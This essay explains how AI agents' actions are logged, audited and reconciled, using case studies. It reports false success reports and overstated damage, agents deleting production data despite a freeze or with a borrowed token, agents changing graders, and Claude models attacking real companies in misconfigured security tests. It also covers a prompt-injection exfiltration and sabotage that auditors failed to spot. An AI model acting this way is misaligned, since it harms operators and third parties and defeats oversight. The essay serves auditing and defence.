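Most of the conditions need more than one measure because a log can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might list every action but record almost no detail about any of them. A log that omits one phase in ten may be missing one step or a thousand.

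An auditor with the two-entry log sees a routine lookup followed by a routine email. If the log included the blocked attempt, the auditor would know to ask what the agent changed before trying again. It may have removed the phone numbers or written them in a form the policy check didn't recognise.

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it reaches minimum scores that suit its use. They don't say how high the minimums should be, so an operator could set them low enough to pass.

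### Rules that a log can't settle

The two-entry log has enough information to check only the rule about approved firms, because it records the recipient. The verdict on the other two rules is "undecidable", meaning the log shows neither compliance nor violation.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable whenever it depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could help decide it. The earlier payment log, which had no field for approvals, is an example. Adding that field makes the rule decidable for future emails but not for old ones.

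The result covers structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. A rule such as "Disclose nothing that could identify the customer" is harder to check, because compliance depends on what a reader could work out from the text.

An approval field can also contain too little. The entry "approved by sales manager, 10:07" doesn't show which version the manager approved, so the manager may have approved the one without phone numbers and the agent may have sent the other. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the record of an approval should identify exactly what the person approved, such as the recipient and the attachment.

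In Zhao's invented example, a company's policy requires this kind of approval, which is recorded on a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server held no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even though the user may well have meant to approve it. For another email, the server's log for that hour had been lost in a move to new storage. Zhao doesn't decide whether that email broke the policy, because the permission may have existed.

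### How much of this exists

Nian and colleagues offer evidence about checks before an agent is deployed, while it runs and after something goes wrong. All of this evidence comes from tools they developed.

A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These findings measure security weaknesses, not the quality of logs. They plausibly but indirectly support the argument that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The raw count also needs caution. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, then classified 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw intentionally gives its extensions broad access.

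A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed record of the call and the decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it can only record calls that pass through it.

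The recovery experiments use text that several agents wrote together and whose log has been lost. While the agents write, the method slightly biases their word choices according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical trace of each author. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its attribution score was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives.

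This could help an auditor find out which agent wrote a harmful paragraph, but not whether anyone approved it, because no analysis can recover a field that left no trace.

### A hash chain with three entries

Even a detailed log is weak evidence if someone can edit it without being noticed. A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to it. Most designs use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible.

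A hash chain links each entry to the one before. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the software calculates an entry's fingerprint from its contents together with the previous entry's fingerprint:

h₁ = H(entry 1, start value)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Here is a chain for the email, with invented four-character fingerprints:

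| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, policy check blocks email | start | a41c |
| 10:07, manager approves new version | a41c | 7e90 |
| 10:08, agent sends new version | 7e90 | c25f |

Suppose the manager tries to hide the blocked attempt by changing the first entry to "agent drafts email". A program that verifies the log recalculates that entry's fingerprint and gets 5b08, which doesn't match a41c. The manager can replace a41c with 5b08, but the approval entry still refers to a41c. Correcting that reference changes the approval entry's fingerprint, which no longer matches the reference in the last entry.

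But a manager who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all three fingerprints in a fraction of a second, making the false chain as consistent as the original. Removing the last entry is even easier, because no later entry refers to it. To catch either change, an auditor needs a record that the manager can't alter, such as a copy of the last fingerprint, c25f, made that evening. The altered log would end with a different fingerprint.

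Digital signatures are another protection. The recording software signs each entry with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures but can't produce new ones. The manager can still recalculate the fingerprints but can't sign the altered entries. Signatures on individual entries don't reveal that the last entry is missing, so the auditor still needs an outside copy of the latest fingerprint or a count of the entries.

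Some systems use one secret key both to create and to verify a keyed fingerprint. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this method on ten-entry logs with five kinds of tampering, including deleting a middle entry and swapping two others. The method detected all 500 attempts, but the simulated attackers didn't have the key. An intruder who controls the computer that holds the key can produce valid entries with any content, whichever method the log uses.

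### A flight recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with a more detailed log entry. Each entry has eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks that ran, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the prompt that the person saw
- the exact command that ran
- the result or change it produced
- the documents and environment involved
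- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The design leaves the model's stated reasoning out of the log, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The entries for the furniture maker's email would include the blocked attempt and what the manager saw before approving the new version.

After about every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree by combining the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. An auditor needs only about seven other fingerprints to confirm that an entry belongs to the batch, and doesn't have to read the other 99 entries. The recorder links the final fingerprint to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a public blockchain, where the company can't change it.

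Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the last event. Adding the batches detected those changes too. A company can also fork its log by keeping two versions and showing each to a different person. Detecting a fork required publishing the fingerprints, because both versions are internally consistent and only one matches the published fingerprints.

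Recording an event took about 48 microseconds. The projected blockchain fees for 100,000 events were $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An intruder can still rewrite events that the recorder hasn't yet published, which could be up to 100 seconds of activity at one event per second with batches of 100.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain and storage that can't be overwritten are enough for an internal audit, without a blockchain. Publishing to a blockchain is more useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a third party to keep the record.

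### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Tamper evidence can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it (the oracle problem) or that the software recorded everything.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify false records. They added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness falsify its records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records.

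The study also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records of those runs looked complete. Such gaps were less common overall. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

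Careful reading is a weak defence against false records. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and gave readers both the altered and the original versions. The AI reader that best told the two apart identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

A second record from outside the harness did much better. It contained the messages between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. In 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, comparing the harness's record with this one exposed 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms. In a harder test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the messages contained the same false result as the harness's record. The test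 program's exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded, still revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

Dai and colleagues found no such outside record in any of 16 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. The best three each kept a log that only allows additions, but the framework itself wrote it. AI models made these judgements from the source code, and two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16.

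Missing entries matter most when a company claims that something always happens. One unapproved email disproves "a manager approves every outside email", so to support the claim, an auditor also needs evidence that the log includes every outside email. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log verifies correctly and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

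### Activity below the tool call

A log can also record every tool call accurately and omit most of what those calls cause. If a coding agent runs a script called build.sh, the log may contain that command and a message that it succeeded. The script can start a dozen other programs, known as child processes, which may read files or contact servers. None of this will appear in the log unless the programs print it.

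Application-level logging records what the agent's software does, such as its prompts and tool calls. System-level capture records activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that both records are incomplete. An application log contains the script an agent ran but not what the programs that script started did. A kernel record contains the file that a program wrote but not the instructions that led to it, so an ordinary data analysis script can look the same as a malicious one.

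AgentSight records both an agent's actions and its messages to and from the model. It monitors the actions from inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, a feature that runs small programs there, and reads the messages before encryption or after decryption. To match messages with actions, it traces which program started which, looks for actions within half a second of a model's reply, and compares file names and commands in the reply with those in the kernel record.

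In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server as if this were part of the build. The monitoring tool, AgentSight, recorded the sequence from the web page to the upload, reduced 521 events to 37, and passed them to a second AI model, which identified an attack. The record contained enough evidence to detect the attack in this case, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the method would work. The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

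Later systems improve on the tracing. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) adds each child process to a watch list as it starts, so monitoring begins with its first instruction. *AgentLoupe* (2026) labels messages and system activity with a shared identifier in the kernel, so they need no matching afterwards. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks files, so it can connect a program that writes a file with one that reads it later. It does not infer what the agent was trying to do.

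System-level capture covers only the machine it runs on. If the agent rents a server from a cloud company, the kernel on the furniture maker's computer records the connection but not the programs that run on the rented server. An operator can also fail to monitor some runs. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

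People can miss a problem even when the records are extensive. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did not distinguish sabotaged research from honest research significantly better than chance.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in some of the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that only pays a furniture maker's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

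The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, a copy of that part of the EU AI Act, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use the system monitor how it operates.

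Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use the systems also have a six-month minimum, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*.

Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log might show that the sales manager clicked "approve", but not whether anyone had told the manager to check for phone numbers.

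The duties have not yet begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market or in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring system without the required logs. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

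## When the log disagrees with the state of the system

Even in an unaltered log, many entries are replies from tools, and a reply often confirms less than what the user wanted done. A "success" reply from a payment service may mean only that the service parsed the request, or that it finished its own part of the job.

| What went wrong | Tool result in the log | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
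| The service only queued the work | "Accepted" | No money has moved, and the payment may still fail |
| Part of the job failed | "Batch complete" | 47 of 50 payments went out |
| The reply got lost | Timeout | The payment went through |
| The target was wrong | "Success" | Another supplier has the money |

Partial failures are easy to miss when an agent works through scripts. Suppose a script copies a customer database to a backup disk and then prints "backup finished". In the usual Linux shells, a script's exit code is by default that of its last command. If the disk is full, the copy fails but the message still prints, so the script returns the code for success even though there is no usable backup.

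### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers dealt with this problem decades ago. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that moves a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The disk at A may return wrong data, the software at either end may copy it wrongly, the network may lose or change part of it, and either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the network errors.

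"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes how to check that a file has been copied correctly from computer A to computer B. B reads the finished file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, A starts the transfer again. This one comparison covers every step in between. The general version, called the end-to-end argument, is that only the applications at the two ends have the information needed to confirm that the job is done, so checks along the way can't replace theirs.

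Programmers at M.I.T. went without the final check because they assumed their network's transfers were reliable. The network verified data on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined the local networks, but it didn't protect data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. Their owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand.

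The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the receiving computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, and only the receiving application could provide that.

For an AI agent, it isn't always obvious where the "end" is. The payment service's confirmation that it sent £4,800 is enough if the furniture maker only wants to know that the service worked. But if the aim is to settle the timber merchant's invoice, the end is the merchant's account, and the confirmation is an intermediate check.

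Intermediate checks still save time. On a network that loses one message in a hundred, a file of 1,000 messages would arrive intact about once in 23,000 attempts, so relying on the final check alone would be impractical. An agent that checks each step likewise finds mistakes sooner, but its operator still needs to check the result.

### A payment that timed out

Suppose the agent sends the £4,800 payment at 14:02 and gives up waiting for a reply after 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have paid the merchant and sent a reply that got lost. Or the request may be in a queue, and the service will pay in ten minutes. The log contains the same timeout in all three cases, so neither the agent nor a monitor can tell from it whether the payment went through.

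If the agent tries again, it pays twice in two of the three cases, and if it doesn't, the merchant goes unpaid in the other. Extra acknowledgements don't solve the problem, because they can get lost too. The agent can ask the service whether the payment exists. A "yes" confirms the payment, but after a "no" the original request may still be on its way.

The usual remedy is to make retries safe. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can't recognise a retry as a duplicate, because it looks like a new message to the network, so the application has to do it. The agent's software can attach an identifier to the payment and use the same one for every retry, and the service then pays only once per identifier. This works in all three cases, provided that the service supports it and the identifier stays the same. A model that writes the second request from scratch may change the identifier,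 so it is safer for the software to supply it.

### Reconciling three payments

Reconciliation means comparing a log with a separately obtained record of what changed, item by item and in both directions. Bookkeepers do this with bank statements. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, gives a version for agents that uses two collections:

- D contains the changes observed in the chosen systems between the start and the end of a run.
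- S contains the irreversible actions that the log records as successfully executed.

Each item is an operation and its target, such as "pay, timber merchant", and repeated items count separately. The run passes if D = S.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has to pay a timber merchant, a varnish supplier and a haulier. The log provides S and the bank statement provides D:

| Case | Successful payments in the log (S) | Payments on the statement (D) |
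|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | Timber, varnish, haulier | Timber, varnish, haulier |
| Unlogged change | Timber, varnish, haulier | Timber, timber, varnish, haulier |
| Logged change that never happened | Timber, varnish, haulier | Timber, haulier |
| Silent partial failure | Timber, haulier | Timber, varnish, haulier |
| Wrong target | Timber, varnish, haulier | Timber, varnish, a different haulier |

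The extra timber payment could have come from a timeout. The log recorded the first attempt as a failure, so only the retry is in S, but the bank carried out both. In the partial failure, the payment service took the varnish money from the company's account but broke down before passing it on, so the log records an error.

A bookkeeper who only looked for each logged payment on the statement would notice that the varnish payment was missing but would not notice the second timber payment. To find that one, the bookkeeper would have to start from the statement and check each payment against the log, much as an auditor picks items from the shelves and looks for them on the stock list.

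Different causes can produce the same mismatch. The unlogged change and the partial failure both leave an extra payment on the statement. Metere's two papers on the subject classify silent failures differently. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the log records a success but nothing has changed, which looks like a logged change that never happened. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026), the log records a failure after something has changed, which looks like an unlogged change. Comparing the log with the system's state finds both, but somebody still has to investigate the cause.

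Timing can also cause mismatches. If a payment is still in a queue when the bookkeeper compares the records, it will be missing from the statement, although nothing is wrong. The comparison can also miss a real problem, such as when a payment passes on Tuesday and the merchant's bank returns it on Thursday.

### What a match doesn't rule out

Some harmful actions don't change the systems being compared. If an agent copies the customer list and sends it to a competitor, the list itself stays the same, so D and S will be equal unless the comparison also covers outgoing messages.

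Other harmful actions are logged correctly, such as a payment to a thief whose bank details were on the invoice. Metere also notes that the comparison doesn't cover the text an action wrote or the amount it transferred. A payment of £48,000 to the timber merchant would match a log entry for £4,800, because both reduce to "pay, timber merchant". An operator can fix this by adding the amount to each item, but there is no equally simple fix for the text of an email.

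D contains every change, not just the agent's, so changes by other people can confuse the result. If an employee pays the haulier by hand, that creates a false alarm. Other people's changes can also hide a real fault. If the log contains a varnish payment that never went out and the employee happens to pay the varnish supplier the same day, the two collections match.

The result of comparing an agent's log with the changes to the system also depends on how the operator identifies those changes. Snapshots taken before and after the run miss anything the agent changed and then changed back, such as giving itself access to a folder for five minutes. A bank statement doesn't have this weakness because it lists every transaction. But it covers only one bank, and it won't show a payment from an account that nobody thought to include.

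Metere reports that the comparison caught every fault without a false alarm in 27,000 generated runs. For each run, a program either inserted one of the four faults or left the run alone. The definitions nearly guarantee this result, because each fault made D and S differ and the comparison looks for such differences. The runs had none of the bank delays, fees or suppliers with two trading names that make real reconciliation difficult.

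The perfect scores in Metere's other paper are weaker evidence for reconciliation. They come from a comparison of Metere's program, enclawed, with OpenClaw, the open-source assistant it derives from, on 1,600 chat messages and log records generated from templates. Only the tests for logged changes that never happened compared D and S. The tests for the other three faults checked whether enclawed's filters blocked messages containing known patterns, such as passwords or phrases telling an AI to ignore its instructions. Metere acknowledges that the filters had been tuned for the patterns in the templates.

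### False reports of success

Reconciliation would matter less if agents noticed when a task had failed. A small series of experiments in 2026 tested this with a browser agent on four tasks. After each run, a program checked the page against a condition for success that the agent had never seen. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent failed and reported success:

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
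|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 | 0 |
| Element count | 18 | 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
| Delete to one | 12 | 2 |

In total, the 160 runs produced 91 false reports of success. Neither model produced a report of failure, although five of Mistral Small's runs on the deletion task reached the step limit without any conclusion.

A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, often failed the login task by logging itself back out. It entered the username and password, clicked the login button and correctly noted that a "Logout" link had appeared, which meant that the login had worked. Then it clicked that link and reported that a "Login" link was present, "indicating a successful login". The record contained a click on element 1, but a reader could recognize the mistake only by knowing that element 1 was the logout link.

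This happened in 34 of 89 runs, and the rate ranged from 10% to 60% across sessions. One person designed and ran all of these experiments, and the tasks were few and simple, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in general. Agents can recognise a failure if it is obvious enough. When the experimenter cut off the login session halfway through the task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

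*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar false reports in a less controlled setting. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, chat and access to a command line. In one case, a researcher, Natalie, emailed a secret to Ash, an agent that belonged to Chris, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With Natalie's approval, it chose what it called the nuclear option and reported, "Email account RESET completed."

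Ash had deleted the email setup on its own machine, but the mailbox was on the servers of Proton, the email provider, where Chris could still see the message. The reset command had succeeded without protecting the secret. It also cut Ash off from its email until Chris reinstalled the software. A log entry for a successful reset would have been accurate, but Natalie needed to know what was on Proton's servers. The next day Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in a published post about the episode.

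Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said they had completed a task but the system's state contradicted their reports. The study aimed to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent reported that it had run commands without permission.

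However, the agent was wrong about the consequences. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that lists database changes among the things it restores.

The agent had overstated the damage, which can do as much harm as overstating success if the user gives up on data that still exists. The deletion command alone could not show whether an older copy survived, because that depended on how Replit stored its backups. Lemkin found out by testing the system. He later told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

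The second deletion was at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions.

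The volume held the live customer data, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so both were gone in nine seconds. PocketOS's most recent other usable backup was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent said afterwards | It had destroyed all versions of the database | It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging |
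| What the request or command showed | Nothing about whether older versions survived | A deletion of one volume, identified by a code |
| What had changed | The live database was gone, but a rollback restored it | The live database and its backups were gone from the customer's view |

The PocketOS request deleted the volume it specified, which it identified by a code beginning 3d2c42fb. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system treated it like any other authorised request. A reconciliation that used the code as the target would have found the deletion in both D and S and reported no mismatch for that volume.

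To detect the wrong target, the operator would have needed a record that the agent was supposed to work only on staging and a way to look up the volume's environment. Comparing the log with the state of the backups would also have shown that they were gone, although the request did not list them separately.

Even the state of the system looked different from inside and outside Railway. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether the data could be saved. Railway later recovered it. Tom's Hardware reports that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, while deletions requested by software, like the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to software requests.

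### Why the final state can't replace the log

Most tests of agents check mainly the final state, which avoids relying on a log that can be wrong about the outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that this approach hides too much, because an agent can reach the right result in ways that its operator would not accept or could not rely on again.

Many of its examples are shortcuts. Agents assigned to fix bugs in real software found the fix in the project's version history. Web agents assigned to research answers found the test's answers online. Others changed the code that graded them. In each case the final result looked like success, and only the log showed that the agent had not done the work the test was supposed to measure.

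Failures can differ just as much. If a test records only whether the task was completed, a coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project. An operator would want to know about that difference before deploying either agent.

The expected final state can also be wrong. The paper examines 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers and a program checks the agents' changes to a database. Reading the logs revealed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some expected answers broke the airline's written policy, some instructions were ambiguous, and some database entries or grading rules were wrong. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

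The score nearly doubled because the faulty tasks, which the models had hardly ever passed consistently, no longer counted. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 amounts to 10, so the rise doesn't show that the agents were twice as good as they had seemed. The researchers also began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which made a rise likely. But they checked each task by hand, and an earlier review by Amazon researchers had flagged 20 of the 25 faulty tasks.

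One objection is that results are what matter, so an agent that finds an unexpected route to the right answer deserves full credit. The paper replies that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut that worked in the test may fail or do damage. The objection is stronger for a single finished job. If the timber merchant was paid the right amount, the furniture maker may not care how the agent found the account number. But the furniture maker should care before giving the agent the next 500 invoices, because an agent that guessed correctly once may guess wrongly later.

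Reading logs takes resources and is prone to error, especially when another AI model does it. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty airline tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. The paper argues that log analysis is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

The log of the PocketOS deletion would have been worth reading even if the deletion had gone as the agent expected. If the volume had belonged only to staging, the company would have lost some test data and might have replaced it within the hour. A check of the live database would have found nothing wrong. Only the log would have shown that the agent had taken a token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

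## Facts outside the log that make an action harmful

Even when a log matches the state of the systems involved, an action may be harmful because of facts outside the log. There are at least three kinds of these facts.

Facts about the *setting* include whether the agent's environment is real or simulated. Many payment services offer a test mode that returns realistic replies but moves no money. If someone at the furniture maker connects the agent to the live service by mistake, a £4,800 payment meant as a test will move real money.

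Facts about *permission* include who owns a system and whether the owner has agreed to what the agent is doing. An agent that logs in to a timber merchant's customer site to download an invoice is doing routine work if the merchant issued the login for that purpose, but it is intruding if an employee guessed the password.

An action can be harmful in *combination* with what other sessions or people are doing. Suppose the furniture maker requires a director's signature for any job that costs more than £10,000. If three agents each pay the same builder £4,800 for a third of one job, they have spent £14,400 without a signature, but each agent's log shows only one acceptable payment.

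### Four security tests that reached the internet

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. In September Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and published a longer assessment.

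Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompts told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connected without either company knowing. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

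| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the agent did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It looked for an indirect way into its practice target | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account |
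| An internal research model | Its practice machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring machine that belonged to a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't abandon the task | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |

The transcripts recorded these actions in detail, and Anthropic found no attempt by the agents to conceal them. The Mythos 5 run alone contained 1,881 actions. But intrusions are expected in the record of a capture-the-flag exercise. In a sealed simulation, a successful upload followed by a login to a database would have been good progress on the test. These actions became an attack on other people because of a network setting that was misstated in the prompt.

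Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which routinely run new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are dangerous. One company's scanner leaked its login details, which the agent used to enter the company's live database. The number of installations alone doesn't show who the victims were, so it can also make the incident look more serious than it was. The same package would probably have done much more harm at 15 ordinary businesses.

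PyPI's automatic checks caught the package days before Anthropic knew about it. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) traced the package through PyPI's public records and found that it was uploaded on 18 July and quarantined within 18 minutes. Its entry in OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software, lists it as malicious from the same day (*MAL-2026-10779*, 2026). PyPI had evidence of a real attack by an unknown author for six days, during which Anthropic had a full record of the author's work but did not know it had extended outside the test.

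The outside record lacked context too. OSV's entry puts the package in a category for campaigns with "clearly malicious intent", and only an update on 9 September added that an Anthropic agent had made it in a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's July announcement hadn't named the package. A member of an online group that tracks AI agents identified it from public data, and Hakan checked the match against details Anthropic had given. PyPI's statistics, for example, included 19 downloads through the standard installer that day, close to the 15 systems in Anthropic's account.

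### How Anthropic found them

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

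The earliest of the three dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident among these runs in August, while assembling material for METR, the evaluation group. The incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

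Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still catch all four about one time in 16. Both stages also relied on transcripts, so they could have missed a run whose transcript showed little trace of the harm.

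Anthropic had stored the transcripts of the first three incidents and found the incidents within a day of starting to look, so much of the evidence had been available but overlooked. Someone first had to doubt that the test machines were isolated. A reader who accepted the prompt's description of the network had no particular reason to investigate a successful attack, because the exercise called for attacks.

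Reading all 141,006 runs by hand was also infeasible. At one hour per run, it would have taken one person about 70 years of full-time work, and the agent was active for 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs behind the four incidents. The first three incidents involved six runs. A reader who caught all six and correctly cleared 99% of the others would still have raised about 1,400 false alarms, and an investigator would have needed outside facts to settle many of them.

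Testing whether the practice machines could reach the internet would have exposed the false assumption that they couldn't, without anyone reading a transcript. Anthropic lists this test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and has since added alarms for unexpected internet access.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

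### A real company that had not agreed

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. After about 1,800 actions without success, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name. Without needing to be told, it called the site a real website in its stated reasoning and described the 433 people in the database as real users.

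The company's site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name, so the agent assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued. It hardly ever questioned whether it had permission. When Anthropic later replayed the run, notices that access was prohibited greatly reduced the attacks, but more evidence that the company was real made no difference.

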